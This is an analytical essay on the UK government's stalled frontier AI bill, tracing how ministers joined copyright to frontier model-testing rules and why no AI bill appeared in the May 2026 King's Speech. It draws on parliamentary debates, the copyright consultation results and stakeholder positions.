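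But the bargain ministers described was only about copyright, and it didn't require model testing to be in the same bill. They might have hoped that developers would accept binding tests in return for easier access to training data, but none suggested such a trade in public. The wish for a bargain therefore explains a comprehensive copyright law much better than the combined bill.

Dinenage's explanation was less charitable. She called the government's approach "a thinly veiled attempt to kick the can down the road". Ministers did want more time, and repeatedly said so, citing the consultation responses. Vallance told peers it would be "very wrong to try to rush" the AI bill. Delay also suited the government's reported wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. There's no good evidence that ministers had already given up on legislating. No bill followed, but they could just as easily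 have meant to legislate and then failed to agree on what the bill should contain.

Ministers may also have had a more defensive motive, though none of them said so. Westminster Brief records a peer warning on 11 June that, since AI was supposed to change everything, "we will discuss this during debates on every Bill". A narrow AI bill would have been the most tempting one to amend. Kyle had assured technology firms that it wouldn't become a "Christmas tree bill", but that promise would have been very hard to keep in a House that had just voted repeatedly for transparency. If copyright was going to get into the bill anyway, ministers had a reason to write the clauses themselves. Of these motives, only this one specifically explains joining copyright to frontier rules.

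### What else could they have done?

The quickest alternative was to legislate through the data bill. Several Labour MPs had asked for a backstop power, which Kyle and Bryant rejected. On 11 June Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, proposed amending the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act to make AI firms state publicly which copyright works they used and how they got them. This duty would not depend on ministers. Works that a firm had licensed would be exempt, which would give firms that wanted to keep their training data secret a reason to pay for it.

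Berkeley argued that the duty respected the Commons' control over public money, because copyright owners would have enforced it in court. He was answering Bryant, who had said the day before that copyright owners rather than the government enforce copyright. But owners would have had to find and sue a company that concealed what it had used, and few freelance illustrators could afford to. Peers accepted the government's amendments instead.

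A separate copyright bill was also possible, and Kidron's amendment 49F had asked for a draft of one. With the nine-month deadline that ministers had offered for their report, 49F would have produced a draft bill by about June 2026, only weeks after the King's Speech in which the combined bill might have appeared. Ministers and peers were therefore closer on timing than they appeared in the debates. But peers wanted the date to be binding and the copyright clauses to be in a bill that didn't depend on anything else.

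Ministers could also have carried on with the narrow bill and left copyright to the reports required by the Data Act. That would have kept their promise to the public about frontier AI separate from a dispute that nobody yet knew how to settle. But it would probably have led to a fight in the Lords, where peers would have started with the same arguments and many of the same votes.

### The working groups

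The expert groups Kyle had promised on 22 May were to work on transparency, licensing and technical standards, and he committed to sharing the results with both Houses. By 10 June Bryant was describing two groups, one on transparency and the other on technical solutions, meaning tools that let copyright owners control when developers use their work.

Bryant wanted the groups to include people from each of the creative industries and British technology firms as well as large American ones, but warned that they might end up with "a very large roundtable". Jones said the groups' work would feed into the report and the economic assessment, and might lead to voluntary arrangements in the meantime, according to Pinsent Masons. By 15 December 2025 there were four expert technical groups, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament.

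The group for MPs and peers got off to a worse start. Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee of select committee chairs, complained that the two relevant chairs first heard of it in an email sent late on Friday night to an unmonitored inbox. More seriously, she didn't think it appropriate to mix select committees' job of scrutinising the government with helping ministers make policy. Bryant apologised for the email and said the group would be only "an informal sounding board".

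Kyle had promised in his first letter that the group would give Parliament "a voice directly into DSIT". In his second, he explained that DSIT would run it with help from the culture department, and that Parliament would neither manage nor pay for it. Dinenage had feared that ministers would use the group to report on their own talks. MPs did not meet until October, and peers did not meet until 18 November, five months after the data bill became law. All of these groups were about copyright, and ministers announced no similar group to work out how copyright would fit with frontier safety in a single bill.

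## Who had a stake in the narrow bill, and whom did copyright bring in?

Copyright widened the range of organisations that met the government about AI. In August 2024 Peter Kyle held a roundtable on AI regulation. The guests named in DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a freedom of information request were Google, Amazon Web Services and the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology firms. On 2 December 2025 DSIT held a session on transparency, and the UK government lists the BBC, Sony Music, the Publishers Association, the Motion Picture Association and the British Library among the attendees, along with Google, OpenAI and Meta.

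### The interests behind the narrow bill

The big developers met ministers early. Kyle met Amazon and Meta on 9 July 2024, five days after the election. On 24 July he met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's work on AI, including legislation and safety, according to an official record quoted in *Revealed*, an investigation by the campaigning newsletter Democracy for Sale. *Revealed* also counts 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft in the second half of 2024, but these covered every subject, so the figure is a poor measure of lobbying on the bill. The Hassabis meeting is better evidence, because the head of a company the law would bind was advising ministers before they had settled its contents.

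The clearest indication of what these companies would have accepted is a joint paper that the Tony Blair Institute coordinated in September 2024. Contributors included a co-founder of Anthropic, policy directors at Microsoft and Meta, and researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, though they did not have to endorse every point. The paper proposed a law that would have been fairly mild for the companies. AISI would report publicly on whether developers complied but would have no power to punish them. Ministers would leave technical details out of the Act and start from safety commitments that 16 companies had already made at the Seoul summit. The paper also recorded the developers' main worry, that sensitive information might leak if several governments demanded deep access to their models.

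AISI had more to gain, since the bill would have made it independent. The institute's paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a cautionary example. That earlier government body was supposed to become independent but never did, and it became less effective as a result. AISI's staff are civil servants and could hardly campaign for themselves, so others did. In a parliamentary debate in June 2026, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko warned that a future government could close AISI or change its purpose overnight (Hansard, 2026).

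AISI did well even without a law. By then it had tested more than 30 models. Tarassenko told peers it was the only government body outside the US with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. But AISI needed Anthropic's consent for that access.

Safety campaigners lost the most from the delay. After Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI complained that there was "still no bill in sight" (City AM, *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*). By June 2026 more than 100 MPs and peers had joined ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models. Safety advocates didn't all want the same law, though. The Tony Blair Institute's paper mainly called for the government to learn more about the models, whereas ControlAI, worried about human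 extinction, wanted much firmer limits.

DSIT ran AISI, courted AI investment and was responsible for copyright law through its agency, the Intellectual Property Office. In September 2024 Kyle described himself to Amazon executives as the "sector's champion", according to documents that Democracy for Sale obtained. A short bill based on promises AI companies had already made would have let his department act on safety without upsetting them much.

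The US government had no formal say, but most of the companies were American. The Tony Blair Institute suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, after the US election, because the result might affect how American companies and officials received it. On copyright, the evidence of American pressure is thin. Lord Pannick suggested in the debate of 4 June 2025, recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), that British ministers had handled the issue so badly because of Washington's concern for AI companies. He pointed out that the head of the US Copyright Office had been sacked the day after she published a report on AI and copyright. Her sacking may reflect Washington's sympathies, but it doesn't show that anyone there asked British ministers for anything.

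The American position on testing shifted in June 2026, when President Trump issued an order on vetting powerful new models before release. Peers disagreed about whether the order made vetting compulsory, but either way a British testing law would have looked less out of step with the US than a year earlier. The American position on copyright had not shifted in a comparable way, and more than 70 copyright cases were before the US courts.

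### The interests that copyright brought in

Most responses to the copyright consultation came from creators and copyright owners. Only 3% of respondents supported the opt-out exception, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many people sent template letters, so the figure reflects how well the creative industries had organised more than it reflects public opinion. Few groups concerned with frontier AI could have organised a similar response.

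Creative organisations mostly wanted to keep the existing law and add a transparency duty to help them enforce it. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected that an opt-out assumed consent instead of obtaining it, and predicted the loss of millions in licensing income. The Society of Authors said the government's proposals were already hurting the market by creating uncertainty.

News publishers might have settled for less. According to the UK government's register of ministerial meetings, Kyle met more than a dozen newspaper groups, from News UK to the Barnsley Chronicle, on 7 April 2025, six weeks after the consultation had closed. In June 2026 Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, told peers that requiring companies to identify their crawlers and explain what they were for would be a start, but that it fell "well short of proper regulation". A government that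 wanted to make a small concession could have started with that requirement.

Copyright owners were in very different positions while they waited. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that the Data Act required, found that most reported licensing deals were between large copyright owners and large developers. About 14 major deals in 2024 involved a content provider with a British parent company, and all were with just four American AI companies. It was often unclear whether freelancers got any of the money.

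A business's size doesn't fully explain whether it could sell to AI companies. Most publishers are small, and the Independent Publishers' Guild said 39% of its members had licensed material to AI companies or were discussing it. But independent record labels told the government that very few of the smaller AI developers had approached them. The difference between businesses that own a catalogue and people who are paid once to add to it is probably more important. An illustrator who has sold the rights to a picture may get nothing when the publisher licenses it, and one who kept the rights must first find out whether a company used the picture. In a survey by a collecting society for artists, 22% of respondents said AI developers had used their work and 63% weren't sure.

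Collecting societies, such as the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) for writers, license the works of many creators together and share out the fees. In an interview in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), Caroline Dinenage called such societies "absolutely key" to a working market and the best protection for smaller creators. The societies usually take a commission, so they also have their own stake in licensing. They would not benefit from a growing market if the largest owners did all the business directly with AI companies.

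The culture department represented these industries inside government, but DSIT was already responsible for copyright law. Adding copyright to the AI bill therefore didn't require another department to write the law, though it gave the culture department a strong claim to be consulted. After the government abolished DSIT, it became unclear which department would write the law. On 13 October 2026, Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright.

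Parliament's culture committees gained attention but little legislation. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, pressed its March 2026 report on the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a Rolling Stone article, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026). In it, she reminded him that music supports 220,000 jobs. Dinenage told ALCS in September that creators were "no further forward" than two years earlier. That was a little harsh, as ministers had dropped their preference for the opt-out exception, which creators had feared most. But there was still no transparency duty. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for one, and the government replied in August 2026 that it was reviewing best practice.

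Technology companies didn't agree with each other about copyright either. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025) said Britain had a chance to become the AI capital of Europe and asked for a broad exception with no opt-out. OpenAI feared having to check before every training run whether more owners had reserved their rights. Google preferred a modified opt-out with a separate exception for research, according to Press Gazette's comparison of their responses. Both companies could train their models abroad in the meantime, and the impact assessment identified no frontier model trained in a UK data centre.

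The Startup Coalition told the government that many smaller British firms build products on other companies' models, often by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised material. A three-person legal technology firm is much less able than Google to move that work to another country. Some of these firms' allies therefore sided with the large developers. The Entrepreneurs Network (2025), a think tank, published a letter in which AI founders, investors and academics asked Kyle to have Kidron's amendments rejected. OpenUK (2025), which represents open-source technology, also wanted a broad copyright exception.

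Firms that only use AI had much less at stake. About 1% of UK businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their adoption of AI. In December 2025, 43% of creative businesses used AI themselves, compared with 25% of businesses generally. RELX, which publishes academic journals and sells analytical software, was among the companies on both sides of the dispute. It thought an opt-out could work with the right safeguards.

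Universities kept their existing right to copy works for non-commercial research. Some researchers feared that lawyers would read the "lawful access" condition too strictly. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for libraries and researchers, objected that a broad opt-out would make people license material again when they already had lawful access to it.

The table below shows how each group stood in late 2026, before any frontier or copyright law had passed.

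| Group | Wanted | Feared | Position without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Light testing rules; easier access to training data | Leaks, detailed disclosure | Gained: no binding UK duties, and training continued abroad |
| AISI | Independence and a permanent remit | Closure by a later government | Mixed: more work and standing, no legal protection |
| Safety campaigners | Binding rules on powerful models | Loss of control over AI | Lost |
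| DSIT, until its abolition | Investment, with some action on safety | A fight with either industry | Mixed: avoided a hard choice, broke a promise |
| US government | Probably few burdens on American firms | Probably foreign rules on those firms | Probably gained |
| Large copyright owners | Licences and a transparency duty | An exception for AI training | Mixed: could sell licences, could not easily check use |
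| Freelance creators | Consent, payment and disclosure | Unpaid use and competition from AI | Lost, apart from the retreat on the opt-out |
| Collecting societies | A large role in licensing | Direct deals that bypass them | Unclear |
| Culture department | Growth in the creative industries | Harm to those industries | Mixed: no exception, no settlement |
| Smaller AI firms | Affordable access to data | Legal costs | Probably lost |
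| Universities | Secure research rights | Narrow readings of the law | Little change |
| Culture committees | Protection for creators | Continued delay | Mixed: more influence, few results |

### One law or several?

The Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors wanted a wide legislative strategy but wrote that "not everything has to go into this first bill". They would have left copyright infringement to existing regulators and had the responsible departments propose new laws where necessary. They worried that the name "AI bill" would mislead people and suggested "frontier-AI safety bill". But they thought the government could justify a narrow bill only if it also published a timetable for dealing with other AI risks and gave existing regulators more money.

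Under that plan, everyone outside the first bill would have had to trust the government to keep to its timetable for later legislation. No creative organisation appears on the paper's list of contributors, and one might understandably have been unconvinced. The law for frontier developers would have come first, leaving songwriters with the promise of a later one from a government that was about to propose a copyright exception for AI training.

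Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, took the opposite view. He introduced his own AI bill in 2023 and renewed the case for it in February 2026 in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*. His bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also put principles such as safety and transparency into law, and strengthen duties on labelling, auditing and the use of copyrighted work. He thought separate rules for each industry left people unprotected wherever there was no competent regulator, and gave the example of job applicants rejected by software.

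This is a reasonable argument for common principles, but a weaker one for putting copyright and frontier testing in the same Act. A jobseeker's right to an explanation, a songwriter's right to payment and a test for dangerous capabilities need quite different clauses. Holmes also wanted companies to use material only with consent and payment where these applied. That would nearly settle the copyright dispute in the creators' favour, and he didn't explain how he would win the votes of the developers' supporters.

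Other peers who wanted legislation disagreed with him about its form. Lord Harper preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to follow common principles, and Baroness Harding wanted a commission to study the subject first. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, defended regulating most AI at the point of use. She ran short of time and said she feared she would not "do justice to the topic of copyright".

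### Does a wider bill attract supporters or opponents?

Political scientists have good arguments for both answers. Work on issue linkage began largely with international negotiations. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that two governments that can't agree on either of two questions separately may agree on both together if each cares more about a different one. Vote trading is the same idea in a legislature, where a member supports a colleague's bill in return for support on their own. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). On this view, copyright could have brought the frontier bill new supporters.

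George Tsebelis's theory of veto players supports the opposite conclusion. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. Adding one never makes change easier and usually makes it harder. It makes no difference if the newcomer's wishes fall between those of the existing veto players, because any change they all accept will then suit the newcomer too.

This example uses invented numbers to show when each argument holds. A positive number means that a group prefers the measure to having no law, and a negative number means the opposite. The safety group slightly dislikes the transparency duty because it would slow down the bill.

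| Group | Testing duty | Transparency duty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Creators | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Developers, if they dislike testing | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Developers, if they accept testing | +1 | −3 | −2 |

Suppose first that developers dislike testing, and that a bill needs the support of two of the three groups. A testing bill gets only the safety group's support, because creators don't care about testing, and a transparency bill gets only the creators' support. A bill with both measures passes despite the developers' opposition. But the deal is fragile, because the safety group and the developers would both prefer to remove the transparency duty. Creators would therefore want both measures in one bill with a single final vote, rather than a promise of support later.

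Now suppose that developers accept testing but can block any bill that leaves them worse off. The testing bill passes on its own. Adding the transparency duty lowers the developers' total from +1 to −2, so they block the combined bill and the safety group loses a law it could have had. A milder duty might pass as part of the bill. If it lowered the developers' total by only half a point, they would still be better off with both measures than with no law, even though they would have blocked the duty as a separate bill.

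Combining measures in one bill therefore helps them pass when neither has enough support alone and no one who loses from the bill can block it. It can also help when those who can block the bill gain more from one part than they lose from the other. It hurts when one part could have passed alone and adding the other turns someone with a veto against the bill.

The second case looks closer to what happened in Britain. The narrow bill had enough votes, since Labour had a large Commons majority and party whips tell most MPs how to vote. The leading developers had already accepted testing voluntarily. But the bill lacked a finished policy and enough ministerial enthusiasm. Creators couldn't supply the policy, though they might have helped with the enthusiasm, since ministers plainly felt more public pressure over copyright than over model testing.

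The vote-trading argument is stronger in the Lords, where a copyright clause might have reduced opposition to the bill. But it wouldn't necessarily have led Kidron's allies to actively support testing. In the June 2026 debate, Lord Black mentioned public safety briefly but spoke mainly about competition and copyright. Lord Watson, who supports ControlAI's campaign, talked about superintelligence and didn't mention copyright. There was some overlap, as Lord Clement-Jones complained about both the broken promise on frontier AI and the treatment of creators. There's no sign that the two campaigns had agreed to help each other.

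The veto argument fits the government's behaviour better. Neither industry had a legal veto, but ministers came close to giving them one by asking the two sides to negotiate a compromise. In March 2026 the government said there was no consensus on how to meet its objectives for both industries, and declined to change copyright law until it was confident of meeting them. If the frontier rules had to be in the same bill, they would have to wait until then too.

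Tsebelis's exception also matters here. Copyright's most powerful opponents were the same large developers that the frontier rules would bind, so on that side the wider bill mostly raised the stakes for companies already involved and brought in few new ones. The main additions were the creative industries and, inside government, the culture department. Copyright owners who wanted every work identified did not hold a position between those of developers and safety researchers.

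A milder compromise may have been possible. Technology companies told the government that they supported transparency if the requirements were high-level and led by industry, and the EU already required frontier developers to disclose some information about their training data. Copying the EU's rules would have added little to what those companies already had to do. But in her first amendment of the final round, Kidron had asked for a way to identify each work, and a general summary of training data would not have let a photographer identify individual works.

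The veto argument can't explain everything, because ministers had postponed the narrow bill before the combined one existed. In October 2026, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree which risks its rules should address and how far they should go. A copyright settlement would not have resolved those disagreements, which were about frontier AI itself.

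## Why was the combined bill missing from the May 2026 King's Speech?

Ministers never gave a public reason for leaving an AI bill out of the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, but by then few people expected a bill. Liz Kendall, who replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, made clear that December that she didn't want one big AI bill. Ministers had also dropped the opt-out exception, the only policy in the copyright half of the combined bill, and had not chosen a replacement.

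### What Kendall said about an AI bill

Within days of Kendall's appointment, PoliticsHome's opinion article *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) urged her to deliver the law Kyle had promised. In December, she listed other priorities to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). They were economic growth, better public services, and a third that combined children's safety online with skills for work. She also told the committee that her vision was "completely in alignment" with Kyle's.

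Kendall moved away from the "comprehensive" AI legislation that Kyle had wanted. At the hearing on 3 December, the chair, Chi Onwurah, asked for a yes or no on whether an AI bill would arrive before a working market in AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. Kendall replied that she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah said that sounded like a no. The areas Kendall mentioned were growth, regulatory problems and protecting children online. She had answered questions about copyright a few minutes earlier but did not connect it to the AI bill.

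Hersey (2025), in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, reported the same day that Kendall did not expect an overarching bill in the next session. The timing makes the remark more significant. Under the government's timetable for a session starting in May, the Cabinet committee that allocates slots would have been checking departments' progress in November or December, and a minister with a serious bid would have been defending it around then.

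Kendall was even clearer on 3 March 2026, before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, by then a member of the committee, had told peers as a minister in June 2025 that she expected any comprehensive AI law to cover the creative sector. She asked Kendall whether the government still intended to give AISI a statutory footing and regulate frontier AI by law and, if not, how AISI could stop a dangerous problem from spreading.

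Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, answered that voluntary collaboration had been very successful so far and that companies had strengthened their models' safeguards after hearing from AISI. He didn't identify any power to compel a company that refused. Jones asked whether the plan was to proceed case by case, without an overall statutory responsibility. Kendall agreed, saying "That is our approach." She gave the example of chatbots, some of which fell outside the Online Safety Act. She planned to close that gap through a policing bill and a children's bill already before Parliament.

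So by March Kendall was putting AI measures into other departments' bills, and neither she nor Mian gave copyright as the reason.

### What the consultation results measured

The government had promised that a person would read every response to the copyright consultation without using AI. The Intellectual Property Office assigned about eighty officials to the task, and the results came out on 15 December 2025, nearly ten months after the consultation closed. The government later gave the final total as 11,520 responses, with 10,110 submitted through an online survey and 1,410 by email.

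The percentages that politicians and journalists quoted cover only the online survey. The UK government published the shares below in its December progress statement. The numbers of respondents are approximate, calculated from these shares.

| Option | Share of online respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence in every case | 88% | 8,900 |
| Leave the law alone | 7% | 700 |
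| Opt-out exception | 3% | 300 |
| Broad exception, no opt-out | 0.5% | 50 |
| No preference given | 1.5% | 150 |

Officials found broadly the same views in the emails, though not all of them stated a preference.

These figures cover only those who chose to answer the consultation, not a sample picked to resemble the population, as in a poll. An illustrator worried about her income had far more reason to fill in a long government survey on copyright than someone who uses a chatbot to write emails. Most responses came from creators and the creative industries. Most of the technology companies that replied favoured an exception, with or without an opt-out, but there were far fewer of them, and a large AI developer's reply counted the same as an individual's. The government also warned that the AI users who responded might not reflect all the sectors that use the technology.

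More than 3,000 responses, just under a third by the government's estimate, drew on letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated. Even if 3,000 of these came through the online survey and all backed compulsory licensing, removing them would still leave about 83% of online respondents choosing that option. Self-selection is a less familiar complaint than template replies but a bigger problem, and adjusting for templates cannot fix it.

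The results did show that the opt-out exception had failed as the compromise ministers intended, whatever the general public thought of it, because so few of the people it was meant for would accept it. Creators rejected it, and some AI companies and researchers also disliked it because other countries were more permissive.

### Starting again on copyright

Kendall laid the progress statement before Parliament three days before the Data Act's deadline (Kendall, 2025). It was mostly a record of meetings. Kyle and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had held two roundtables with the creative and AI industries in July, and a third followed in September. The four expert groups first met between 24 November and 4 December. One was to examine what a legal transparency duty might include, such as summaries of training data or details of crawlers. Detailed work on the copyright half was therefore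 only beginning when a bill for May should have been well advanced.

On 13 January 2026 Kendall and Nandy appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. According to the transcript, Nandy said "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model". Kendall agreed that announcing a preferred option, and an unpopular one, was "probably the wrong approach". When the chair asked whether they would take a definitive position in March, Kendall said they hadn't decided. Nandy said both industries wanted certainty but that rushing could "make a mess".

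Oliver Ilott, the senior DSIT official for AI, explained why the opt-out was hard to design. If opting out takes effort, it burdens creators, especially those who work alone, but if it is very easy, everyone may do it and developers will get little of the material the exception was supposed to provide. He also described a blogger who quotes a paragraph from a novel in a review. Nothing on the web page marks the paragraph as the novelist's, so a developer copying the blog can't tell that the novelist has opted out. Nandy said the government had not fully understood these difficulties before the consultation and had no workable opt-out proposal.

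Nandy was firmer about transparency. Lord Knight, the Labour peer who had sided with the government in the last vote on Kidron's amendment, asked whether a transparency duty would be mandatory once ministers had found a workable version. Nandy said the government had already committed to legislate and had "not yet heard a reason not to do that". Kendall was more cautious, pointing out that many of the larger AI companies opposed detailed disclosure and could carry on training their models in the United States.

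Kendall also insisted that licensing, transparency and any exceptions had to be dealt with as a package. Chris Bryant had made a similar argument against Kidron's amendments. The drawback in both cases was that transparency, the part closest to agreement, had to wait for the part on which the two industries disagreed most.

The package she described was entirely about copyright. Only one suggestion that afternoon linked it to frontier AI. Viscount Colville proposed that a regulator hold AI companies' training data in a "black box", so that copyright owners could ask whether their work was in it without seeing anything else. He first suggested Ofcom, the communications regulator. When Kendall said Ofcom had enough to do, he suggested AISI, which tests frontier models. That would have given AISI a role in enforcing copyright. Nandy said she and Kendall would be keen to hear more.

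### The March report and impact assessment

On 18 March 2026 Kendall (2026) published the two documents that the Data Act required. In one of them, a report, the UK government wrote that a broad copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It did not name a new preference or rule out another kind of exception. Ministers would gather more evidence and consider alternatives.

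The government gave several reasons for waiting. It didn't know whether changing copyright law would bring much AI investment to Britain, or how much copyright was holding back ordinary businesses' use of AI. American courts were still deciding whether developers there could train on copyrighted work without permission, and the EU was reviewing its transparency rules. These uncertainties are real, but most of them already existed in December 2024, when the government still stated a preference, and some could take years to resolve.

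The report promised further work in four main areas:

- **Digital replicas.** These are AI imitations of a person's voice or face. Existing law covers some of them but not all, and the government would explore options including a new right over one's own likeness.
- **Labelling.** Respondents broadly agreed that AI-generated content should carry a label, but many wanted different treatment for work that a person had made with some help from AI. Ministers would look for best practice with industry.
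- **Creators' control.** The government would encourage the use of technical tools for reserving rights, and keep under review whether they needed regulation.
- **Transparency.** Industry and experts would help develop best practice on disclosing training material, which would "inform any future potential legislation".

The last of these was a retreat from January, when Nandy had described transparency legislation as an existing commitment. Two months later it was only a possibility. The government decided not to intervene on licensing for the time being.

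The government made only one firm proposal to change the law, and it concerned a side issue. Since 1988 the UK has given copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. The government proposed to end this protection unless someone produced evidence that it was still valuable, while continuing to protect work that people make with AI's help. Pinsent Masons described most of the remaining plans as a monitoring brief, and Osborne Clarke's *Intellectual property* said the government had put the issue off.

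The UK government's impact assessment explains some of this caution. The creative industries added £146 billion to the economy in 2024, while the AI sector added about £12 billion and employed an estimated 86,000 people. By 2030, AI firms might be adding £20 billion to £90 billion a year, and the use of AI across the whole economy might add £55 billion to £140 billion.

None of these figures shows what a change in copyright law would do. For that, officials would have needed to know how many developers would move training to Britain, how much they would pay for licences, and how many would withdraw their products if the rules became too strict. They had no reliable estimates, so they gave no monetary costs or benefits for any of the four options and didn't recommend one. They described the likely effects in words instead:

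| Option | Possible gain | Main risk or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | The licensing market keeps growing | Little training of general-purpose models in the UK |
| Require a licence in every case | More licensing income for copyright owners | Foreign developers delay or withdraw services |
| Broad exception | The most help for AI firms | Weaker incentive to invest in creative work |
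| Opt-out exception | Some help for AI firms, and perhaps more licensing | Depends on whether opting out works, and has little legal effect on training abroad |

The assessment was not designed to support a bill, and the government said any future legislation would need its own full final-stage assessment. Even if ministers had chosen an option on 18 March, they would have had about a month before the Cabinet settled the programme for May, with no draft published and no costings. They could have won a slot for a bill with some details missing, but were much less likely to win one for a bill without a policy.

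### What the Lords committee recommended

On 6 March, twelve days before the government's report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed a policy to ministers in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). The committee had heard from 21 witnesses, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). It blamed widespread unlicensed copying and a lack of transparency, not outdated copyright law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026).

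It therefore wanted ministers to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and build policy around licensing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that it also asked for a transparency duty more detailed than the summaries the EU requires. These proposals could have kept the copyright half of an AI bill quite short, since the basic law would not have changed. Deciding how much detail to require would still have been difficult, though a smaller task than rewriting the rules on copying.

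The committee's economic argument was less careful. It called weakening copyright a "poor bet" and, according to 150sec's *UK House of Lords calls for safeguards for creative industries*, compared £124 billion from the creative industries in 2023 with £12 billion from AI in 2024. But the official definition of the creative industries includes software and computer services, which include a good part of the AI sector. In the government's 2024 figures, software and computer services accounted for £62 billion of the creative industries' £146 billion. The remaining £84 billion is still seven times the size of the AI sector, but the relative size of two industries doesn't show how much either would gain or lose from a new law.

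The government replied to the committee in a joint letter from Kendall and Nandy, which UK Parliament lists as dated 12 May, the day before the King's Speech. In Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Baroness Keeley, the chair, welcomed confirmation that the government no longer preferred an opt-out exception. This fell short of her committee's request that ministers rule the exception out, because they could still return to it.

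### What the King's Speech offered instead

The July 2024 speech included a line about the most powerful AI models. The text of the 2026 speech, in the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The programme contained 37 bills, none of them on AI or copyright. Three were drafts, on conversion practices, ticket touting and taxis. A draft AI bill would have let the government show progress without committing to a final text, but the programme didn't include one.

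AI appeared in the briefing notes, mainly under the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let ministers set up "sandboxes" where existing rules are temporarily relaxed so that companies can test new products under supervision. The notes mention AI medical devices, crewless ships, and possible AI sandboxes covering several industries. If a trial went well, ministers could quickly make the change permanent. The government said this was not deregulation and promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights.

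The sandboxes were meant to remove obstacles for firms that want to sell or use AI products, whereas the narrow bill would have added duties. The notes supported the case for the sandboxes by reporting that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital.

Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plans in the speech to regulate AI further, including on copyright. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* noted that several other bills, such as those on cybersecurity and competition, would still affect AI companies. That fitted the case-by-case approach Kendall had described. A week later the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", according to Westminster Brief.

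### Did the copyright delay keep the bill out?

Reports of a delay come mostly from a Financial Times story in early March 2026. PYMNTS's *UK Government Delays Planned AI Copyright Reforms After Creative Industry Backlash* (2026) gives the fuller account. An unnamed person familiar with the government's planned response said that copyright was "going to be kicked down the road". Officials close to the matter also did not expect the May King's Speech to include an AI bill, and thought that any changes to policy or the law might slip into the following year.

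Both predictions came true, so the newspaper's sources evidently knew what was happening. But PYMNTS's account doesn't quote any of them saying that the bill was missing *because* copyright was unresolved. The two pieces of news appear side by side in a story about copyright, so readers could easily take one as the cause of the other.

Some of the coverage encouraged that reading. Engadget's *UK government delays AI copyright rules amid artist outcry* said the government was still working on a "data bill" that would let AI companies train on copyrighted works without consent. The data bill had become law nine months earlier and had left copyright law unchanged. Engadget treated that bill, the copyright reforms and the AI bill as more or less the same thing, so a delay to one looked like a delay to all.

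Officials discussed AI rules and copyright separately. Kendall explained that she didn't want a big AI bill by talking about dealing with particular harms, while the government cited weak evidence and a lack of consensus for not changing copyright law. The closest they came to linking the two was Baroness Lloyd's ambiguous remark in November 2025 about waiting for the copyright talks to finish. But ministers' silence isn't strong evidence against a link, because they avoid discussing bills before a King's Speech. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government cited this convention and referred back to Kendall's remarks of 3 December.

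The unresolved copyright policy was enough to keep the combined bill out of the speech, because its copyright half had no content. But it doesn't explain why ministers didn't return to the narrow bill, which needed no decision on training data. Kendall had turned down a broad AI bill more than three months before the copyright report, and by March she was defending voluntary testing on its merits. The copyright dispute she inherited may have helped put her off large bills, but she never said so in public.

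## How much of the delay came from adding copyright?

Adding copyright explains some of the AI bill's delay, though probably less than half. The bill was already late when copyright was added in June 2025. Ministers had missed one expected date and were about to miss another, and the reported reasons were unrelated to training data. By early December 2026, the bill was about 23 months behind its earliest expected date.

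### The dates that slipped

In autumn 2024 people expected the bill before Christmas. RPC's *The UK's new AI Bill*, a law firm's briefing, describes it as "expected later this year". Kyle doesn't seem to have promised that in public. At the Financial Times conference in November he gave the date as 2025, which Linklaters' *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety* reports as a plan to table the bill "next year". He spoke in the week of the American presidential election, so ministers had probably given up on introducing the bill before Christmas by the time they knew who had won.

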